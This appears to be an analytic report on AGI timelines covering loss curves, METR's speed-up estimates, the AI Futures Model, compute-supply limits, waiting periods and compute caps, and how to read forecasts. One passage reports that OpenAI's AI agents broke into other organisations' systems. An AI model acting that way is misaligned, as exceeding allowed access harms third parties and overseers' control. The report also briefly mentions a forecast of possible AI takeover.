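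OpenAI puts GPT-4's loss on its test set at about 0.91 and says a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. It expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace and 2.7 years at the earlier one, so the timing depends heavily on whether the cause of the acceleration lasts.

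AI-driven research may explain the pace of progress, in which case the pace should hold or increase as the models improve. The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. By then it also had much more computing power than its earlier training runs had used (a compute overhang).

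The timing fits this explanation. The loss began to fall quickly around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw calls the explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not claim it is definitely true.

If gw is right, the long-run average predicts future progress better than the recent slope does. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the mathematical results of September 2026, an average of 0.043 a year. That is twice the earlier rate but less than a third of the recent one. At the average rate, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 17 months.

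Anthropic's record gives gw some support. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That would fit a company catching up after falling behind on pretraining. Still, the two companies test on different data, and AI may have helped OpenAI's staff turn old ideas into a working training run. The philosopher Toby Ord fears that the sharp bend may be partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

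Anthropic's acceleration needs a separate explanation, because it appears in benchmark scores and started earlier, in late 2025. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replies to METR's assessment, arguing that Anthropic adopted reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's went through a similar change in late 2025.

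The two accelerations are about the same size. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best ECI score rose by 90% in April 2024, and METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic is also a 90% increase. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of that time were too weak. If the same change in training methods explains both accelerations, there is less left to attribute to AI-driven research. If AI assistance were now doubling the pace of progress everywhere, progress in OpenAI's models should have sped up a second time, to about four times its original pace. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this at the frontier.

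METR attributes most of the present pace to AI, but it also thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025, so its account partly agrees with this one. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have kept it going after the easiest gains ran out. An earlier forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on compute. If that share is now large, the lack of a slowdown is some evidence that a new cause has taken over. But companies have not published enough about their spending to show whether it is.

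### Why the measures disagree

OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change at that time. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December 2026 that this is because models also differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, for example when they reason step by step before answering. Improvements in this ability raise benchmark scores even if the base model predicts text no better than before.

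A steady rise in the ECI could hide a change in one part of training. As a hypothetical example, suppose the index rises 14 points every year. Before 2026, 13 of those points come from better use of output tokens and 1 comes from lower pretraining loss. In 2026, 7 come from each. Pretraining now contributes seven times as much, but the index still rises at the same rate.

According to Techkoll, Kaplan describes the opposite case at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss. The METR note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its research reports. If the hypothesis is right, the sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean OpenAI is approaching AGI seven times as fast, because pretraining has improved while gains from reasoning have slowed, and the total may have changed little.

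### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about data that companies already have or could easily collect:

| Explanation | Useful data | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do more of the research | Progress by similar teams with and without the newest internal models | Teams with the models progress much faster |
| OpenAI had stored-up ideas and unused compute | The date of each idea and the compute used in each training run | Most ideas date from before 2026, and the loss soon falls more slowly |
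| Reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late | Anthropic's compute for reinforcement learning in each quarter | Progress speeds up with this spending and slows when its growth slows |
| Companies ran more experiments | Compute for experiments in each quarter | It grew unusually fast after October 2025 |
| Models use output tokens better | Benchmark scores with a fixed limit on output tokens | Scores follow the loss more closely |

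Comparing teams would be the most informative test, because the other tests rely on timing and several things changed at once. A company could give the newest models to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before other teams get them. Companies would be reluctant to slow their own staff, but even a short trial would give better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel.

Some of the remaining data already exist. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each. Davidson wants companies to publish how well new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale, which would also improve estimates of r. Anyone can use public models to run the test that limits output tokens.

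### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project uses the feedback loop to forecast dates. Its AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company. The number of experiments the company can run depends on its computing power and on coding labour from people and AI systems. The value of those experiments depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing what to test and drawing the right conclusions. The experiments improve the company's algorithms, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, which improves the AI systems' coding ability and research taste.

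The simulation runs many times with different plausible values for uncertain quantities, such as how fast research taste improves and how much experiments limit progress. This gives a probability distribution for milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

METR's assessment surprised Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

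On 10 November the group therefore discarded every simulated run that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up and looked at when the remaining runs reached SAR. It compared the result with several simpler methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating the research taste of AI systems | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up from each additional ECI point | July or December 2027 |
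| Extrapolating how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | During 2027, if a software intelligence explosion occurs |
| Extrapolating how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives a date later than February 2027 if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because the speed-up usually grew faster than that in the runs that matched only the November figure.

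Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the earliest forecast, gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a more demanding milestone than AGI as defined here.

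The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than six separate forecasts would be, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and METR's report was the largest single influence on the revision. Filtering also assumes that the model's structure is right and only its numbers were wrong. When a result had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of the model, the structure or the measurement may be wrong instead. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model failed but reached no firm conclusion.

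The 1.7-fold figure is uncertain. Applying METR's 80% share, in logarithms, to its range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2- to 2.4-fold. With a share of 44%, as in the example based on Tadepalli's argument, a doubling of progress would imply only a 1.36-fold speed-up. That would have been much less surprising under the model, and the filtered runs would probably reach SAR later.

However, an early date does not depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. Extrapolating research taste from the faster recent trend gives SAR by the end of 2027, even assuming that AI does not accelerate progress any further. Much of the revision therefore comes from a new measurement of how fast research was already going in October 2026. The forecast still depends on that pace continuing for another year, and it might not continue if it came from stored-up ideas or a one-time gain from reinforcement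 learning.

Davidson sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and more moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. That acceleration remains possible even if AI added little labour during the recent speed-up. If other inputs did not grow faster either, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would be a reason to raise the estimate of r.

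## How far slower computing growth or deliberate delay would move the date

Forecasts of AGI within a few years mostly assume that computing power keeps growing quickly and that nobody deliberately holds progress back. But chip factories, power grids and lenders may not keep up with demand, and companies or governments may decide to slow down. The length of the delay would depend on what keeps growing in the meantime.

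### A model in which progress follows compute

METR's time horizons and the compute behind leading models both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

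C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how much additional experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The lower equation is the research equation without labour.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, because the additional experiments then just make up for the additional difficulty. Suppose companies also split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. The two equations then combine into one:

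growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. They use about 0.95 for λ/β, so ten times more compute for both training and experiments would eventually lengthen the horizon about 7.7-fold.

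The two trends alone could not establish this result, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates have a constant ratio between their growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. AI companies' research staff also grew quickly in those years. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their model because they find it plausible that experiments are the main constraint. When they add human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference, but the model assumes that no amount of AI labour can speed up research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion.

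One test of the claim that γ is constant used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families.

A single slope explained 90.6% of the variation across 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

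This is a reasonable check on half of the model. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, and most of the horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. It does not test the more doubtful half, that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

### Why distant milestones slip the most

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown delays milestones by very different amounts:

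| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

A slowdown doesn't delay milestones that models have already reached, and it delays the others more the further off they were. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due in mid-2028 slips by six months, while one due at the start of 2032 slips by four years. Models reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so more of the remaining progress toward the 80% milestone happens at the slower rate.

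The bottom row uses the flattening that remained in the Llama and Qwen data after the adjustment. This flattening adds five years to the delay for one-week tasks, more than the slowdown adds in the main version of the model. The data cover so few models that the flattening could easily be an accident of the sample. If it is real, the delays in the other rows are lower limits.

### What has happened to time horizons since

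In this model's past trend, horizons doubled every seven months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR's November figure was 3.6 months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. For models to reach tasks of that length in 2029 with a seven-month doubling time, they would have needed horizons of 4 to 13 hours in November 2026. METR has already measured up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, so at the recent pace models would reach one-month tasks around September 2027. That is before compute growth slows in OpenAI's projection, so the four-year delay would disappear.

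Much of the seven-year delay would disappear too. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that in September AI could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. Its extrapolation of progress since 2024 reaches one-month tasks in 2028.

Faster progress is also hard to reconcile with the model. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so for horizons to grow tenfold a year, compute should have to grow roughly tenfold a year too. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of AI chips has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One company's compute could have grown faster than the total, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

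Something other than total compute must therefore have contributed, and the effect of a slowdown depends on what it was. If companies gained mainly by moving compute into reinforcement learning, they have already used much of that opportunity, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, it now takes up most training compute. Horizons might then grow in proportion to compute again, from a higher starting point. If AI researchers caused the acceleration, progress could continue through a chip shortage, provided they can make good use of the chips companies already have.

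### How much future compute is already committed

Very little of the compute that developers will have in 2030 exists today. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will supply 9% of the total computing power in two years and less than 1% in four. Growth may already be slowing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If that rate continues, growth in the total stock will fall towards 2.5-fold a year, but today's chips would still supply under 3% of the total in four years.

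Orders, construction and leases settle some of the rest. Changes in industry forecasts give a rough idea of how far ahead these commitments reach. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of global spending on AI chips by 28% for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40% for 2030, to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Its cuts for Nvidia, the largest supplier, get deeper each year:

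| Year | Cut in Nvidia's expected computing revenue | Cut in expected power use of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 14% |
| 2028 | 39% | 35% |
| 2029 | 56% | 50% |
| 2030 | 66% | 59% |

These are one firm's revised estimates, and they do not count cancelled orders. But one quarter's news removed two-thirds of a supplier's expected revenue for 2030, which could not have happened if contracts and half-built data centres had already fixed spending up to that year. By this measure, most of the chips for 2027 are fairly secure, while most of those for 2030 depend on decisions that have yet to be made.

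How firm a commitment is also depends on who is paying. SemiAnalysis made the cuts mainly because AI companies added revenue more slowly than expected in the third quarter and because lenders and investors offered less money, especially for projects without the backing of a large cloud company. Nvidia sells more to small cloud operators, whose funding has become riskier. SemiAnalysis left its 2027 and 2028 forecasts for Amazon's own Trainium chips unchanged. It also expects delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity that was due between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so even projects due to open in less than two years can slip.

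Even a large cut in spending may delay AGI only slightly. If compute is growing threefold a year, spending 28% less in 2028 sets compute back by less than four months. Spending 40% less in 2030 would have a bigger effect because growth is likely to be slower by then, with SemiAnalysis now expecting spending to rise only about 10% a year between 2028 and 2030. If compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, the computing power of new chips will grow about 1.65-fold a year, and the 40% cut will set it back by a year. However, if algorithmic efficiency also keeps tripling every year, the same cut delays reaching a given level of effective compute by only about four months.

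### What could slow growth around 2030

Limits on supply give a similar figure. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced production to mobile phones. AI chip output could therefore grow much faster than total chip output by taking a larger share of it. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chips now take about half, so their share can double only once more.

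Growth after that would require new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If each generation of chips also improved by 30% a year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. The article estimates that progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly. Under the proportional rule from the compute-slowdown model, two years of growth at 3.3-fold a year would take 5.9 years at 1.5-fold, which is within the longer estimate.

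A report by the consultancy Gartner suggests that access to power may constrain AI more than chips do by 2030 (summarised in Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). 80,000 Hours calculates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028 if sales hold steady, so ten times as many chips would need 40%. Chuang (2026) argues in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is* that the shortage has already moved from processors to memory chips.

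A shortage of one component does not necessarily reduce what AI companies can do with the others. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Forecasts that count only FLOP can therefore miss improvements in how well chips run AI systems. These improvements matter more once AI systems do research.

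None of these limits is completely fixed, and buyers with enough money can loosen most of them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price for it. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on factories and equipment over five years, and AI companies with trillions of dollars in revenue could fund far more. The limits around 2030 therefore depend on how useful AI has become by then. Companies will have little trouble paying for power stations if their models can do most office work, but may struggle to pay for their existing data centres if their models have stalled.

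A war over Taiwan would disrupt computing growth much more sharply. 80,000 Hours thinks it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of new AI chips, although factories elsewhere might restore some supply within a couple of years. It estimates that a conflict, an economic crisis or a regulatory crackdown could delay larger training runs by several years. Research using existing chips would continue, so the delay to AGI would be shorter if better algorithms were enough to reach it.

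Before delaying a published forecast to account for a slowdown, it helps to check whether the forecast already includes it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), for example, adjusted its projections for slower growth in training compute and research staff. Delaying those projections again because chips are scarce would count the same shortage twice.

### How a deliberate delay passes through the feedback loop

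In a deliberate delay, unlike a shortage, somebody chooses which input to restrict. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes several options for the American government. It could stop companies from improving their best models for a time. It could require them to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on published safety research. It could also restrict the models they use for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

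A delay can postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, although the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

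The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep running experiments and finding better algorithms during the delay, and the postponed training run will use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra progress a newer model would have brought during those six weeks. Losing two to three days out of 42 is equivalent to doing research 5% to 7% more slowly over that period. If a rival is ahead of Anthropic, the delay does not change when dangerous capabilities first arrive anywhere.

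Companies could also slow progress by waiting before they use a new frontier model for research on more capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days as an experiment. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

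Both delays are more than twice as long as the wait because the wait applies to every new model. But researchers lose much less than the full wait each time, since they can keep using the previous model. Häggström (2026) imagines six more generations of models before AI reaches a decisive level of capability, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, more than double the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found.

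A simplified calculation shows where figures like theirs come from. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that the speed of research is proportional to their capability, and that capability doubles every 120 days without a wait. With a 60-day wait, researchers always use a model that is 60 days out of date. Once the pattern settles, that model is 77% as capable as the newest one, so research runs at 77% of full speed and each doubling takes 120/0.77, or about 157 days. If superintelligence is four doublings away, the results are:

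| | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model in use, compared with the newest | 100% | 93% | 77% | 48% |
| Time for each doubling | 120 days | 129 days | 157 days | 252 days |
| Time for four doublings | 480 days | 517 days | 626 days | 1,008 days |
| Delay | None | 37 days | 146 days | 528 days |

The close match with Gould and Bostock's 37 and 126 days is partly luck, because the 120 days and the four doublings are invented. The pattern is more reliable. Each additional day of waiting delays superintelligence slightly less than the one before, because waiting slows progress, so the older model falls behind more slowly. A waiting period also has more effect when progress is fast. If capability doubled only every two years, a 60-day-old model would be almost as good as the newest one.

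The delay also depends on how far away the milestone is. According to Lifland, a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone SAR, when AI can fully take over AI research, by about two months. It would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, because more generations of models come before it. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm it, since both come from models by the same group.

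Restricting compute slows research immediately, even if new models are barely better than old ones. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine compute caps with deployment lags. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027, down from 64% in their example, would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year.

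A separate estimate makes a one-year delay plausible. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that 3.5 times as much compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast, because additional experiments and AI workers help less and less. By the same relationship, cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would make research a little less than half as fast. Eleven months of work would then take about 23 months, a delay of about a year.

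Parrack also argues that going slower might not delay AGI. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of them after its AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. A company that avoided such accidents by working more carefully could finish just as soon. The argument holds only if the accidents take up more time than the care needed to prevent them, so it is more convincing for modest safety measures than for a cap that halves the speed of research.

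All these estimates depend on how strong the feedback loop is. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model in which AI systems learn more slowly to judge whether a research result will prove valuable in practice. Without any deliberate delay by companies or governments, this one change moves the projected arrival of AI that can outperform top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That twenty-month difference is several times as long as the delay from a 60-day wait.

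### Whether progress catches up after a pause

Critics of pauses often argue that AI development catches up afterwards. If companies stop training larger models but keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they end the pause with a compute overhang and better methods. Their next training run can then go straight to the level it would have reached without the pause.

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, half of it from compute and half from algorithms on a logarithmic scale, and AGI is three years away. The effect of a 12-month pause depends on what stops:

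| What stops for 12 months | Orders of magnitude lost | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs only | 0 | None |
| Training runs and research on algorithms | 0.5 | 6 months |
| Training runs, research and new chips | 1 | 12 months |

In the top row, companies make up all the lost time before AGI is due, except for the time the new training run takes. If AGI had been only six months away, the same pause would have delayed it by six months, to the end of the pause. Progress would also arrive in one large jump instead of several smaller steps, giving people less warning of what the next model could do.

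Some proposals try to avoid this problem. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes letting companies continue training a model while they wait to use it, partly because delaying training lets unused algorithmic improvements accumulate. The feedback loop then runs more slowly throughout, so there is less unused progress to recover.

Under a cap on research compute, companies can use the remaining chips to serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The additional sales might have paid for more chips by the time the cap ended. The company in Larsen and Dean's example could then immediately raise its research compute more than fourfold, though it could not immediately make up the research it had missed.

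OpenAI's pretraining loss may have fallen so quickly in 2026 because the company applied accumulated ideas and chips all at once. If so, a delay in one stage of training can be followed by rapid catch-up. But OpenAI's researchers kept working during the delay, so this is evidence only about pauses that let research continue.

The overhang argument depends on companies being able to develop their methods without large training runs. The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew with compute, so tests on small models would have shown little of it. If the next important methods also work only at large scale, researchers cannot fully develop them during a pause in training, and some of the expected catch-up will not happen.

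It also assumes that investors would keep paying for chips that companies may not use to train better models. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks investors would not. He or she argues that rising investment drives most of today's progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably turn into an AI winter (a long period without much funding or interest), when only falling chip prices would push AI forward. If compute per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year but investment stopped rising, compute would take almost three years to grow as much as it recently has in one.

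SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2030 spending by 40%, partly because of a single quarter of disappointing revenue growth, which supports part of this argument. But the effect of a pause depends heavily on what it restricts. Companies that are still allowed to sell their existing models would keep their income and their reasons to buy chips, whereas a ban on new data centres would end those purchases and much of the industry that makes them possible.

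Losing a year of investment could delay AGI by more than a year if it falls during a period of unusually fast growth. Suppose compute is due to grow threefold a year for two more years and 1.5-fold a year after that, and AGI requires 27 times today's compute. Developers would reach AGI in 4.7 years. If chip purchases stop for the first year and the fast growth still ends on schedule, perhaps because lenders lose interest, they would need 7.4 years, a delay of 2.7 years. But if the fast growth ends because of a shortage of factories, and the lost year postpones that shortage by a year, the delay is only one year.

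## How to read an AGI forecast once its causes are separated

Readers often cannot tell whether a date for AGI allows for delays like these. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were unclear about this until August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that the project's supporting documents implied that its dates allowed for government intervention, but the forecasters had hardly thought about the question and some were assuming the opposite. The project's dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

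### What current forecasts assume

The group's November forecast and the one that 80,000 Hours published in October both expect fast progress, but they concern different milestones and rely on different causes:

| | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 80,000 Hours, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | SAR, and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | AI that can have transformative effects |
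| Forecast | SAR probably in 2027; 35% to 65% for expert-level AI before 2028 | 40% in the next few years, 30% after that but before 2036, 30% for all other outcomes |
| Computing power | Growth slows gradually | Training compute at least triples each year until 2028, then probably grows more slowly |
| New ideas | Algorithms keep improving, with diminishing returns | At least one new source of progress by 2030 |
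| AI-run research | Already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and will add more | Works at least a little in the fastest scenario |
| Deliberate slowdown | None that is substantial | No major pause |

Other forecasters accept much of the same evidence but don't draw the same conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Mowshowitz also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. That forecast is about losing control of AI, so it isn't directly comparable to a date for AGI. Metaculus asks when a qualifying system will actually appear, so its date of about 2033 should already account for the chance of a slowdown.

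Many forecasters with later AGI dates disagree with those with earlier dates about the step from SAR to AGI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often think that AI will need data from other kinds of work, which faster AI research may not supply. Suppose collecting that data will take until 2036 regardless of progress in AI research. AGI would then arrive in 2036 even if SAR moved from 2029 to 2027. If AI researchers can find a way to use less data, AGI would arrive earlier too.

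### What a trend line takes for granted

A forecast that extends a trend line also depends on such arguments, because it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue at the same rate or that something else will make up the difference. 80,000 Hours describes how reinforcement learning made up the difference when growth in pretraining slowed. It expects researchers to keep finding replacements as long as computing power and research talent keep growing. The trend in capabilities therefore depends on the trends in those inputs.

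Frontier AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has more than tripled annually for over four years. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion, which 80,000 Hours takes as a rough sign that AI is close to doing most remote work. At 2026's rate of 5.5-fold a year, revenue would reach that level in 2.7 years. But a company can also speed up its revenue growth by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would slow the research that might lead to AGI.

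The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by relating revenue to capabilities instead of time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion therefore takes 30 points, or two years if the index rises 15 points a year. If a shortage of data centres slowed the rise to 10 points a year, the same growth would take three years, but extrapolating from past revenue would still give two.

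The same update uses a simple model to predict the Automated Coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model starts with how many times faster AI makes programmers today, u, and assumes that u − 1 doubles every d months until u reaches 20:

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a twofold speed-up and a doubling time of five months. From August 2026, that gives 5 × 4.25, or about 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives:

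| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Programmers are already 4 times as fast, not 2 | September 2027 |
| Programmers are only 1.04 times as fast | April 2030 |
| u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | November 2027 |
| The Automated Coder requires a 32-fold speed-up, not 20-fold | September 2028 |

The alternative values all come from the update. Fourfold was the average answer in an Anthropic staff survey in April, and 1.04 is about the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers possible. Switching between these two estimates of how much AI helps programmers today moves the milestone by more than two and a half years, even if assumptions about the future stay the same.

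Staff reports are also hard to interpret. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98% of them than give up its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using frontier models instead of the older GPT-5.2. On Tadepalli's assumptions, this implies that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast with frontier models as with GPT-5.2. The full speed-up is probably larger, because GPT-5.2 already gave some help, but it is hard to see how it could be sevenfold.

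Kokotajlo found that estimates based on time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave similar dates, so he became somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The update acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views.

A trend is also weak evidence about conditions unlike those that produced it. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls AI-driven research one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody has observed what happens when research talent is far more plentiful than compute.

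### Why so much probability falls before 2031

80,000 Hours considers AGI more likely to arrive in the next five years than in the five after them, because the inputs to AI progress are growing unusually fast now and probably cannot do so for much longer. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and another two tenfold increases would take it to 300,000.

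Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 through 2030, if it has not arrived already, and a 4% chance in each year after that. The chance that AGI still does not exist at the end of 2030 is 0.85⁴, or 52.2%. A year later it is 52.2% × 0.96, or 50.1%, so the median falls in early 2032. Small changes to the early years move it a long way:

| Yearly chance, 2027–2030 | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median |
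|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 2037 |
| 12% | 40% | Mid-2035 |
| 15% | 48% | Early 2032 |
| 17% | 53% | Late 2030 |
| 20% | 59% | Early 2030 |

The median is sensitive to small changes in the forecast because little probability falls in each year after 2030. If the median is after 2030, adding or removing one percentage point of probability before 2031 moves it by about six months, compared with about six weeks if the median is earlier. Two people whose medians are 2030 and 2035 may therefore differ by only 13 percentage points on the probability of AGI in the next four years, which is small given how little anyone knows.

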